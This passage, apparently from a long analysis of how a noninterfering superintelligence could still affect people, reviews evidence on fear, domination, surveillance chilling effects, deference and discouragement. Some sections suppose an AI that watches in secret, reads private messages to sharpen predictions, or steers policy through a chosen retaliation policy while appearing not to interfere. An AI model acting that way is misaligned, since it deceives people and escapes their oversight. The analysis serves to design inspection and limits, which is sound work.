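The effect of fear alone is hard to measure because the things that people and animals fear usually do some harm as well. Zanette, White and colleagues (2011) separated the two in wild song sparrows on small islands in British Columbia, where predators normally take at least half of the young. They protected every nest with electric fencing and netting, and continuous video confirmed that predators took no eggs or nestlings. Loudspeakers played sounds in the territories of 24 females every few minutes, day and night, four days on and four days off, throughout a 130-day breeding season. Twelve females heard predators such as hawks, owls and raccoons. The other twelve heard similar-sounding harmless animals, such as a honking goose in place of a cawing raven.

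The females that heard predators produced 40% fewer offspring that year. They laid fewer eggs, a larger share of the eggs failed to hatch, and more of the nestlings died. Moderate losses at each stage could produce such a total, since three successive losses of 16% would leave 0.84³, or about 59%. The frightened birds nested in denser, thornier plants, sat on their eggs for shorter periods and brought food less often. Their broods weighed less, and were colder ten minutes after the mother left the nest. Zanette and colleagues thought the full effect on the population was probably larger, because poor feeding and stress could also shorten lives, but they didn't measure survival after the young left the nest.

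In *Frightened birds make bad parents*, Yoder cautions that this was a short-term response, which many animals may be able to offset by changing their behaviour in other ways. In a later experiment, *Fear of Predators Suppresses Neurogenesis in the Brains of Wild Songbirds*, 12 captive chickadees showed lasting changes in the brain after exposure to predator cues. Another, *Predator egg‐induced non‐consumptive effects suppress spider mite survival and reproductive performance*, found that stress from predators' eggs slowed the growth of mite populations, even though no predator ate any mites. The mite experiment is closer to a presence effect, since eggs can't move or attack.

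The sparrow experiment shows that expecting harm can do damage even when the harm never comes, but its 40% figure doesn't tell us what would happen to people. Sparrows evolved among hawks, and the fences protected only their nests, so the adults had good reason to be afraid. People have no evolved response to a superintelligence. They can read the treaty, ask what protects them and notice over the years that nothing has happened, although they can also frighten one another with rumours. The experiment also varied what the birds heard, while real predators lived around both groups. In the plateau case, this is more like the AI making threatening noises than existing in silence.

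Schneier (2011), in *Feeling vs. Reality of Security in Sparrows*, drew the lesson that sparrows that feel insecure raise fewer surviving young, whether or not the danger is real. Even if the AI's promise protected people as well as the fences protected the nests, their fear could still harm them if they didn't believe the promise.

### Domination without interference

According to the republican tradition of political philosophy, the AI would make people unfree even if nobody feared it. In this view, people are unfree when they are dominated, meaning subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it. A slave is therefore unfree even if a kind master never gives an order. Philip Pettit, the tradition's best-known living defender, says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain of the other's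 choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. A democratic government can tax people without dominating them because they can contest its decisions and, in the end, remove it.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that a superintelligence would be people's master even if it cared about them. It might consult them before acting, but he thinks consultation isn't enough unless people can stop the AI when they remain unconvinced, and writers on superintelligence generally assume that they couldn't. A guarantee that the AI will never want to harm anyone wouldn't satisfy him either, because the AI still could if it wanted to. It would have to be incapable of acting against people's interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. Sparrow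 doubts that anyone could impose such limits, and is unsure whether a mind that had them would count as an agent. Fixed desires would also lock in any mistake about what people's interests are. He concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people living under a superintelligence to fail it, because they would have a strong incentive to please the AI in case it turned against them.

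All of this applies to the plateau, since the promise changes what the AI does but not what it can do. Domination still differs from a presence effect. If everyone in the country forgot that the AI existed and lived exactly as they would have without it, there would be no presence effect, but Pettit would still call them unfree.

Two other philosophers, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, hold that people lose freedom only through actual or probable interference. Kramer gives an example that closely resembles the AI on the plateau. A giant who is stronger and cleverer than everyone else in his community could easily rule it, but he hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. If there is almost no chance that he will come back and interfere, Kramer sees no significant loss of freedom.

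Republican theorists object that on this view people could make themselves free by flattering a tyrant until he left them alone. Carter and Kramer answer that a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to them. People who are safe only while they flatter the AI are not free to both stop flattering it and stay safe. Similarly, if the AI would probably cut the cable in response to a mine, the country is not free to have both the mine and the cable.

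The disagreement is easier to see if we split the probability of interference in two:

P(interferes) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to interfere with someone in a given year and would succeed 99% of the time. A human neighbour has a 1% chance of trying, but the police and courts would stop 99% of attempts. The neighbour is then about 100 times as likely to interfere successfully, and so is the greater threat to freedom on Carter and Kramer's view. Pettit is concerned with whether an attempt would succeed, so on his view only the AI dominates the person.

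Carter and Kramer seem right that a remote possibility of interference takes away less freedom than a likely one. But there is no track record from which to estimate that a superintelligence's chance of interfering is one in a million. If people can't tell how likely it is to try, they have good reason to care about what would stop it, even if they reject Pettit's definition of freedom.

Thomas Simpson raised a different objection in 2017, arguing that nobody could ever be free by the republican test. Enough people acting together could overpower anyone, and a state strong enough to prevent this would depend on people who could also combine. If everyone is already dominated, the AI adds nothing new. Frank Lovett and Pettit replied that a crowd whose members might combine is not yet an agent with the power to interfere. By their standard the AI would still dominate people, because it is already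 organised and needs nobody's agreement. Even if Simpson is right, the difference in degree is large, because the AI could act as soon as it decided to, while ten million people would first have to persuade one another, which takes time and gives some warning.

### Who could enforce a commitment

A promise does not reduce the AI's power if the AI can withdraw it at any time. Ending the AI's domination would require something other than its goodwill to make it keep the promise.

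People could enforce the promise by, for example, controlling the plateau's only power supply, but an AI that can build its own power stations would soon escape that control. A second superintelligence could police the first, but it would then have the same unchecked power. Two equally strong AIs might check each other, and people would be safe for as long as the two stayed rivals. This brings back Simpson's problem in a worse form, because the dangerous coalition now needs only two members.

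The AI could also give up some of its means of interfering. It could dismantle the satellites that pass over the country, or move its factories to the orbit of Neptune, where a command from Earth takes about four hours to arrive and a spacecraft takes years. Inspectors can count satellites more easily than they can verify an AI's intentions. The AI could rebuild what it had dismantled, but people might see it doing so and have time to respond, so giving up these means would reduce its domination without ending it.

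On Carter and Kramer's view, even an imperfect commitment restores freedom to the extent that it makes interference less likely. Such a commitment could revive the mining bill if members came to think the chance of retaliation was below their 0.1% threshold.

### Choosing a policy as a signal

A commitment also carries information. If the AI could adopt any of *N* policies and people think each equally likely, learning which one it has chosen tells them

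log₂ *N* bits

before it has done anything under that policy. With eight options, that is 3 bits. It is an upper limit, because people may already expect a particular choice. If they were 97% sure that the AI would choose noninterference and thought the other seven options equally likely, they would learn about 0.28 bits on average.

The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of situations a policy covers. Suppose parliament is considering 20 projects, and the AI's policy specifies whether it would retaliate against each. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, such policies, so the choice of one can carry 20 bits. The slow cable from the plateau would take about seven and a half years to carry as much. If parliament then drops every project the AI would retaliate against, the AI never has to retaliate. Someone who watched only what the AI did afterwards would see no interference,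 although it had chosen which industries the country would have.

The purge test detects this only if the history starts before the AI chooses its policy. If it starts afterwards, the policy is part of the starting state and purging leaves it in place. People learn nothing new from a known policy that never changes, but it still keeps the mines closed. If the AI can revise the policy every year, it can send a new signal each time. A binding commitment would prevent those later signals but not the first.

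The country could shrink the first signal by writing the policy itself. If the AI can only accept or refuse a single text, its answer carries at most 1 bit instead of 20. But officials who wanted the AI to accept would leave out anything they thought might make it refuse, as Crowe's colleagues did with Parliament.

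## How passive observation changes behaviour

The AI can also influence people by watching them, even if it never uses what it sees. Strict noninterference allows it to watch, but people are influenced once they believe it may be watching.

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful behaviour because they believe somebody may be observing them. Suppose a woman in the country is thinking of going to a demonstration. She believes the AI may record who attends, she thinks the record could harm her one day, and she weighs that against her reasons for going. She stays at home if

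*p* × *c* × *L* > *v*

where *p* is how likely she thinks it is that the AI will record her, *c* is the chance that a record leads to harm, *L* is the size of the harm and *v* is what attending is worth to her. If *p* is 20%, *c* is 1% and *L* is $100,000, the expected cost is $200. She stays at home if attending is worth only $50 to her.

The formula doesn't include whether the AI is recording anyone. If it photographs every face in the square and nobody suspects, *p* is zero and there is no chilling effect. A false rumour that it has cameras could raise *p* to 20% and keep as many people away as real cameras would at the same *p*.

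People may fear harms other than punishment. In an early account of chilling effects from 1978, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer emphasised fear of prosecution under vague laws. Daniel Solove later added worries about embarrassment and the authorities labelling someone a deviant or a criminal.

### Reading and searching after June 2013

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described programmes such as PRISM, which had collected data from large internet companies since 2007. Most people learned of this surveillance only after the documents were published, so the disclosures are a useful test of how believing they are watched affects people's behaviour.

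Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted the total, Y, to

Y = β₀ + β₁ × (months since the start) + β₂ × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + β₃ × (months since the disclosures)

Here β₂ measures a sudden jump or drop and β₃ measures a change in the trend. He left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to it. The other 47 articles immediately lost about 694,000 monthly views, or 24%. Before the disclosures, their readership had been growing by about 41,000 views a month, and afterwards it shrank by about 26,000 a month.

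The sudden drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time. Penney therefore compared the 30 most sensitive articles, which lost 26% of their views, with 23 articles on subjects such as domestic security agencies, which lost 19%. He describes the 19% drop as statistically insignificant, although his table marks it as significant. After a correction for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last, the drop for the comparison articles shrinks to 7% and is no longer significant, while the drop for the sensitive articles is still 25%. But a rough calculation from his standard errors suggests that chance could explain the gap between the two groups with or without the correction.

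The change in trend is harder to dismiss, because readership of the sensitive articles went from steady growth to steady decline, while the security articles, articles on infrastructure and Wikipedia's most popular pages showed no significant change of that kind. But the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, and some of the decline may have been that interest fading. Penney also couldn't tell where the readers lived or whether they had gone to other websites for the same information.

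He asked 415 people to rate the topics from 1 to 5. On average, they rated how likely they were to get into trouble with the government for reading about a topic at 1.95, and how likely they were to avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring people online at 2.62. This fits Solove's account better than Schauer's, since people expected to avoid topics that they didn't think would get them into trouble.

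Traffic to the Hamas article suggests that a chilling effect can weaken when people want information badly enough. The article normally got about 72,000 views a month but got 1.2 million in July 2014, a year after the disclosures. In terms of the formula, the Gaza war raised *v*. Penney also considers another explanation, that the war attracted new readers who knew or cared less about surveillance.

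*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google Trends to follow 282 search terms in eleven countries before and after the disclosures. Independent raters had judged how sensitive each term was. According to Penney, searches for the sensitive terms fell by about 5%. Priceonomics reports that both Americans and foreigners searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the government, such as "nerve agent". Foreigners also searched less for personal terms such as "gender reassignment", but Americans didn't. One possible reason is that American law gave foreigners much less protection from the NSA. The people next to the plateau would resemble the foreigners, since they have no say in the AI's rules. The study shares some limits with Penney's, because people may have moved their searches from Google to other sites, and Google Trends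 gives only the relative popularity of a term.

In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2015), 25% of Americans who had heard of the US government's surveillance programmes said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat, and 17% said the same about their use of search engines. These figures may be too high, because many studies have found that people who say they care about privacy do little to protect it.

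For *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes in Iraq, reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet, and asked how willing they would be to respond. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that people who supported or tolerated surveillance were less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them. If this is right, convincing people that the AI has good reasons to watch them might not stop them from censoring themselves. But Stoycheff measured only what people said they would do, and her result depends on comparisons between subgroups of a fairly small sample.

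### Pictures of eyes

Other researchers have tested whether people react to a mere hint of being watched. In 2006 Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported that users of a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much into an honesty box when a picture on the wall showed eyes instead of flowers.

Later work has mostly found smaller effects or none. Stefanie Northover, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes two analyses that pooled earlier experiments on generosity. They found that eyes had no significant effect on how much people gave (2,732 people) or whether they gave anything (19,512 people). *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, a larger review by Wang, Wang and Chen, included other behaviour and found a small effect of 0.117 standard deviations. This means the average person who sees the eyes behaves better than about 55% of those who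 don't. The effect may be stronger for bad behaviour. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* (2019) found that eyes reduced it by 35% across 15 experiments with 2,035 people.

Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, replied that most of the failures came from laboratories, where people already know an experimenter is watching, so a picture can add little. He still expects an effect when people don't know they are in an experiment, few real observers are around and few people behave well unprompted. Pollet, in *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect*, describes three experiments that met at least the first of these conditions. Researchers dropped 540 addressed letters in Dutch neighbourhoods, and printing eyes on the envelopes did not significantly change how many came back.

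These results suggest that a reminder of the AI, such as a visible satellite, would have little effect on people who didn't think it was watching. They don't undermine the research on surveillance, where people believe in a real observer, because a picture can't report anybody. But believing in an observer may not be enough to change behaviour either. In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* (2021), people who had to divide money publicly felt more observed than others did but were no more generous.

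### Being judged by an AI

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images. They told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. In both groups, the best 30% of captions earned a bonus. Workers who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters against 229, but spent less time on them. Their captions were slightly worse than the other group's captions of the same length, whether humans or an AI graded them. About 20% of them seemed to get help from other software, judging mainly by pasted text, compared with about 10% of the other group.

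People also present themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found, across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, that they described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. In one study, participants rated on a scale of 1 to 7 how analytically they approached tasks. The average was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor.

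The cause seems to be a belief that AI values analysis. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to consider that they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at, the difference disappeared. When they asked people to explain why it might also value intuition, the difference reversed. They also surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had not been told who was assessing them. Those who more strongly suspected an algorithm reported adjusting their behaviour more, though the correlation was only 0.12. People can therefore adapt to what they imagine an observer prefers, as well as to being observed. If people in the country thought the AI respected only calculation, some might hide their other qualities from it, even if it had no such preference.

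Researchers disagree about whether people mind being watched by software more than being watched by other people. In four experiments, Schlund and Zitek (2024, *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*) found that people under algorithmic surveillance felt less autonomous, performed worse and were more inclined to resist than people under human surveillance. In five experiments, Raveendhran and Fast (2021, *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*) found that people accept tracking more readily when only technology is involved, because they expect it to judge them less. The findings are compatible if people accept software that only records them but dislike software that evaluates them. People would probably see a superintelligence as more like the second kind, since they would assume it could judge them.

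Most of this evidence comes from jobs, applications and short online tasks, where the observer's opinion determines who gets paid or selected. An AI that has promised to leave people alone offers no such reward, so its effect on them could be much smaller. The effect could also last for decades, which none of these experiments can test.

### Whether observation alone is interference

In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that let the authorities open mail and tap telephones without necessarily telling the people affected. The lawyers couldn't show that they had been monitored, but the European Court of Human Rights let them bring the case because secret surveillance could otherwise be impossible to challenge. It held that the law's mere existence created a "menace of surveillance" for everyone it could apply to, which interfered with their right to respect for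 private life and correspondence. Germany still won, because the Court found the interference justified and the safeguards adequate.

*Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) concerned equipment that gave the Russian security service direct access to mobile-phone calls. The Court held that a person can complain about a surveillance law without proving that they were a target. The law must be one that could affect them, such as a law covering everyone who uses a telephone. They must also show that their own situation puts them at risk, unless their country offers no effective way to challenge secret surveillance. The Court ruled against Russia because its law lacked adequate safeguards against abuse.

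The US Supreme Court took a different approach in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a challenge to the Army's collection of information on civilian political activity. As Penney recounts, the Court held that people could not sue over a subjective chill alone; they had to show a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, four months before the Snowden disclosures, the Court rejected a suit by people who had spent money to keep their communications from the NSA, and called those costs self-inflicted. On that reasoning, any harm to people who avoid the square because of the AI's satellites would also be self-inflicted.

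Penney hoped that figures like his would help plaintiffs show an objective harm. The organisation behind Wikipedia was then suing the NSA, partly because, it argued, surveillance deterred its readers. An appeals court allowed the case to go ahead in 2017, but the government eventually won by invoking state secrets.

The two courts were partly answering different questions. The American judges in *Laird* decided who may sue, and didn't find that surveillance was harmless. But the difference matters for a treaty with an AI. The European rule treats a presence effect as interference, because the existence of the power to watch affects people. The American rule requires that the observer has done something to a particular person, or is about to. A country that adopted the American rule might have no complaint until the AI used its records against somebody, and by then it might be unable to prove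 where the AI got its information.

### Announced observation, secret observation and a promise not to look

An AI that announces it is watching is being honest, but people who fear the consequences will change what they do. Some of the changes may be good. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026) cites a measurement in which hospital staff cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when somebody was observing them and 1.48 times when nobody was. But an AI that watched openly would learn how people behave under observation, and could overestimate how often staff normally clean their hands by a factor of about two and a half.

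People may also give up something useful because of how using it looks to others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied on an AI's recommendations 14% less if they knew that a personnel specialist would see how much they relied on them. Their accuracy fell from 79% to about 76%.

Secret observation avoids both problems as long as it stays secret. But it deceives people who believe they are alone, and it makes the AI better at predicting them. In the earlier review board example, reading the members' private messages might improve the accuracy of the AI's predictions from 70% to 90%, which would raise its success rate from 37% to 69%. Reading the messages has no effect that anyone could notice, so it passes the purge test. The influence comes later, when the AI chooses which plans to submit.

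Secrets also come out. If there is a 2% chance each year that people discover the watching, the chance that they discover it within 50 years is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The chilling effect would then begin suddenly, as it may have in 2013, and people would have good reason to doubt the AI's other promises.

The remaining option is to promise not to look, which helps only if people believe it. The woman who values the demonstration at $50 will go if the promise convinces her that *p*, the chance of the AI recording her, is below 5%. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues that telling people nobody is watching still makes them think about being watched, and that they may become more candid or more guarded depending on how much they trust the claim. A promise could therefore worry people who had never considered the AI's satellites.

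Time alone won't settle the doubt about watching. An AI that watches in secret and never acts on what it sees looks exactly like one that isn't watching:

P(nothing happens | secret watching) = P(nothing happens | no watching)

Decades in which nothing happens therefore can't lower *p*, but they can lower *c*, because people learn that no one who went to a demonstration has been harmed. That might be enough to change the woman's decision. If she still thinks *p* is 20% but comes to believe that *c* is 0.2% instead of 1%, the expected cost falls to $40 and she goes.

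The AI also can't avoid receiving some information. The country's radio signals reach the plateau, and its copper orders affect the price the AI pays for copper. A workable promise would have to distinguish information the AI may collect from information that reaches it anyway, and limit how the AI uses the second kind.

### Limits on collection, retention, aggregation and use

Collection is the easiest to check, because it depends on equipment. The smallest detail that a satellite's telescope can distinguish on the ground is about

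1.22 × wavelength × altitude / mirror width

A telescope 500 kilometres up with a mirror 10 centimetres wide can distinguish details of about 3.4 metres in visible light. It could show that a crowd had gathered but not who was in it. Distinguishing details of 10 centimetres would take a mirror about 3.4 metres wide. A treaty could limit the size of the mirrors, and inspectors could measure them before launch. They would also have to check for groups of small telescopes, since several working together can resolve finer detail than any one alone.

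A limit on retention would require the AI to delete data within, say, a day of collecting it. This lowers *c*, because a record that no longer exists can't harm anyone ten years later. But deleting a day's photographs wouldn't erase what the AI had already learned from them, such as a minister's illness or how crowds behave. Inspectors would need to examine what the AI had learned as well as what it had stored.

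Under a limit on aggregation, the AI could keep totals but nothing about individuals. It might record that about 40,000 people were in the square, adding random noise as in differential privacy. This protects each demonstrator much better than it protects the country. Penney's data were monthly totals that identified no reader, yet he could use them to look for a change in the behaviour of millions. An AI with similar totals for every street and shop might predict an election or a bank run without knowing anyone's name.

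A limit on use would let the AI look only for certain purposes, such as warning ships about storms. Schlund and Zitek found that people minded algorithmic surveillance less when its stated aim was to help them develop rather than to evaluate them, which is some evidence that purpose matters to people. But this limit depends most on trust, because an AI that has seen a demonstration while looking for storms can't easily make later decisions as if it hadn't. If it then changed its shipping schedule, outsiders couldn't tell whether the demonstration was part of the reason.

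*Zakharov* suggests that anyone who suspected the AI of breaking its limits could ask an independent inspectorate to examine the AI's records and sensors, without having to prove anything first. This would give people a reason to lower *p* that the AI's own assurances can't provide. The inspectors would need extensive access to the plateau, so the country would have to monitor the AI closely to be confident that it wasn't watching people.

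## Deference, discouragement and changing values among people who know of a superior mind

Even if inspectors convinced everyone that the AI wasn't watching, people in the country would still know that it could do almost everything better than they could. Some might give up work they would otherwise have enjoyed. Others might stop trusting their own judgement, or change their minds about what is worth doing.

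Evidence of such effects is scarce because most studies look at people who use AI, while a presence effect has to be found in people who only know about it. People usually start using an AI around the time they learn of it. If the members of a chess club play differently after a powerful new program comes out, they may have practised against it, copied its moves or lost heart at its strength, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes. People may also react to what an AI publishes. Mathematicians who read about an AI's proof are responding to something it did, even if they have never used it, so its influence on them is a signal rather than a presence effect.

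### Golfers and Tiger Woods

Economists have a simple explanation of why a much stronger rival might discourage people. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, describe a model in which a player's chance of winning a prize, R, depends on effort, x, multiplied by ability, θ. With two players, the first player's expected profit is

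R × θ₁x₁ / (θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂) − x₁

and when both players choose their best response to each other, each puts in effort worth

R × θ₁θ₂ / (θ₁ + θ₂)²

Two equally able players competing for a $1 million prize each put in $250,000 worth of effort. If one is nine times as able as the other, both put in only $90,000, because the weaker player has just a 10% chance of winning and the stronger one doesn't need to try as hard. With more players, a strong rival can raise or lower effort. A second prize also encourages effort, since the others can compete for it even when one player is certain to come first.

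In *Quitters Never Win*, Brown (2011) tested the idea on professional golfers by comparing tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. When he played, the other golfers took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the whole tournament, roughly 0.3% of a typical total of 280. The effect varied with how well Woods was playing. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009) reports that Brown attributed the effect to reduced effort, not intimidation.

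Other researchers dispute almost every part of this. *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008) found that Woods's presence had only a small effect on the whole field, while golfers who played alongside him scored 0.462 strokes per round worse than normal. That suggests nerves or noisy crowds more than reduced effort. But Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo used the tour's nearly random pairings and found no sign that playing alongside Woods made anyone worse. Connolly and Rendleman argued in 2014 that Brown's result disappears when the analysis adds missing tournaments or allows for conditions that all the players in a tournament share. Wind, for example, can raise everyone's score, so the scores from one tournament aren't independent measurements.

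Babington and colleagues got estimates close to Brown's in men's golf but couldn't rule out chance. They found no robust effect in women's golf or in men's and women's skiing, each of which had a dominant champion. They even found weak evidence that lower-ranked women skied better when the champion, Lindsey Vonn, was racing. However, they list several studies that support Brown, including one of computer programmers competing against stars. Discouragement of this kind probably exists in some contests, but it seems to be small and easy to miss.

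Even if Brown is right, she measured the effect of competing against Woods, not the effect of knowing he existed. The golfers knew about him whether or not he had entered that week, and anyone who had given up golf because of him wasn't in the data. An AI that stays out of human contests is comparable to Woods in the weeks he didn't play, which were Brown's baseline.

### Go before and after players had the programs

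The board game Go provides better evidence. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, and CNN (2019) reported that he explained his decision by saying that even if he became the best human player, there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated". This is an unusually direct description of a presence effect, because the program bothered him without his having to play it again. But he was also suing the Korea Baduk Association, the professional players' body, over membership fees, and The Next Web's *World champion Go player retires* (2019) reports that he didn't deny the dispute had influenced his decision. Unlike most people who know about AlphaGo, he had also lost to it in public. The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024) reports that he later described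 that loss as his "entire world" collapsing.

Other Go professionals kept playing and improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by how far it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the move that KataGo, a superhuman program, would have made. The quality of play had hardly changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to make novel moves, which departed from all previously recorded games, earlier in the game. A player's first novel move was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves before the programs appeared, and about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

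Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain this, because the quality of play also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in positions too far into the game for anyone to have memorised. These findings suggest that players weren't discouraged, but they don't separate the effect of knowing that AlphaGo existed from that of having similar programs to study.

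*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, separates the two using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. From March 2016 these players knew about AlphaGo and could study its games, but they could only guess at its reasons. In October 2017 programmers released Leela Zero, a free program that showed which moves it had considered and how likely each was to win. The gap in quality between the players' moves and the program's barely narrowed in the 19 months before that release but clearly narrowed afterwards. Players on military service, who had little access to the programs, didn't improve even then. However, they could enter at most one tournament a month, so they may have been out of practice.

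Choi and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that players improved more if they were younger or lived in countries with more exposure to AI. Professionals everywhere had presumably heard of AlphaGo, so this also suggests that the improvement came from using AI. *Computers and chess masters* puts the gain in Choi's study at about two percentage points in less than two years.

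For 19 months, then, knowing about a superior player had little effect on the quality of professional play. This doesn't rule out discouragement, because the quality measures cover only games that people played and leave out professionals who retired and children who never took up the game.

Interest in Go seems to have grown, if anything. Lee wrote in *8 years later* (2024) that the game became more popular in Korea after his match, though the piece appeared on the blog of Google, which had an interest in good news. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* also describes the programs as a boon to Go, partly because Lee's defeat was widely reported and partly because players gained good tools for learning. The publicity would have drawn people to Go even without the tools, so a superior mind can attract people to an activity as well as discourage them from it.

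### Mathematicians in 2026

The students in the plateau example gave up mathematics because an AI existed. In early 2026 a real high-school student wrote to Martin Hairer, a Fields Medallist (one of the highest honours in mathematics), to ask whether the subject would lose "a part of its magic" if a machine were much better at solving problems. According to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), Hairer replied that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he hadn't seen a language model produce a genuinely new idea.

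By September Hairer was one of 25 Fields medallists who had signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao, another of them, published on his blog. The declaration accepts that AI can now solve major open problems. It argues that AI companies harm mathematics by treating these problems as benchmarks, when solving them is only a means to understanding. It also warns that a flood of rushed results could break the chain through which mathematicians pass ideas to one another and to students. Over 7,000 people signed it within about a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The same page includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thinks the objections will seem less convincing over time. He points out that mathematicians have often changed their minds about what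 counts as understanding, as when they accepted proofs too long for any one person to absorb.

The declaration doesn't claim that mathematicians have lost their motivation, but three MIT mathematics students asked about that directly in a survey of 268 early-career mathematicians, most of them graduate students, at nearly 60 institutions. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports that about 70% thought they had become less likely since mid-July to continue a career in mathematics, and 9% more likely. (VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề* puts the first figure at 76%.) About 76% felt less drive to work on hard problems, according to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, and 59% were unsure whether mathematics would still be a meaningful career for them in ten years.

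These striking answers reflect several causes. About 76% also expected permanent university jobs to become harder to get, which is a reason to leave even for someone who loves the work as much as ever. Many respondents used AI themselves. They were also reacting to a stream of published results, and the survey closed just after OpenAI released hundreds more on 6 October. An AI that kept its promise to the country would publish nothing there and take nobody's job. The students circulated the survey as an online form, so people who were upset may have been more likely to answer it. It also recorded people's expectations during a few turbulent months, and some who expected to leave will probably stay.

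Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes more hopeful conversations from a few months earlier, with more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in July. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. Even those who expected AI to surpass people at every mathematical task thought this wouldn't change why people want to do mathematics. But Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was pessimistic about the profession and was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

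Students reacted to OpenAI's October release in opposite ways, according to The Indian Express' *'Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee'*. Some used it to learn about open problems in fields that interested them, but doctoral students were also nervous about discussing unfinished work in case an AI solved the problem before they did. That possibility alone could stop researchers from talking to one another, and mathematics could suffer even if nobody leaves it.

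Computing may show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Enrolment in US computing degrees has fallen recently, after many years of growth. Some students may think there is no point in learning a skill that AI has mastered. Others may have seen that there are fewer entry-level programming jobs, or may be leaving a field that had grown unusually fast. Enrolment figures alone can't separate these motives, and only the first resembles a presence effect.

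### Deferring to a better judge

Psychologists measure deference by asking people for an estimate, giving them advice and letting them revise. The weight of the advice is

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a woman guesses that 30,000 people attended a demonstration, hears an estimate of 50,000 and settles on 36,000, her w is 6,000 / 20,000, or 0.3. Suppose neither she nor her adviser is biased and their errors are independent. The most accurate weight is then

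w = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ₁ is the typical size of her errors and σ₂ the typical size of the adviser's. It is 0.5 if they are equally good and 0.99 if the adviser's errors are a tenth the size of hers. So on a factual question, somebody who wanted to be right should adopt an honest superintelligence's answer almost completely. The cost is that people who always do this can't notice when it is wrong or dishonest.

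In practice people give advice less weight than that, though some give more weight to advice from software than to advice from other people. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same advice a weight of 0.45 if they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they believed it came from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experts gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to abandon it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster.

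In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested deference to AI chatbots by giving 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, and secretly varying whether the chatbot was right. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people with no chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done didn't remove this pattern. Social pressure can reduce deference, as it did among the workers who relied on an AI less when a personnel specialist could see them doing so.

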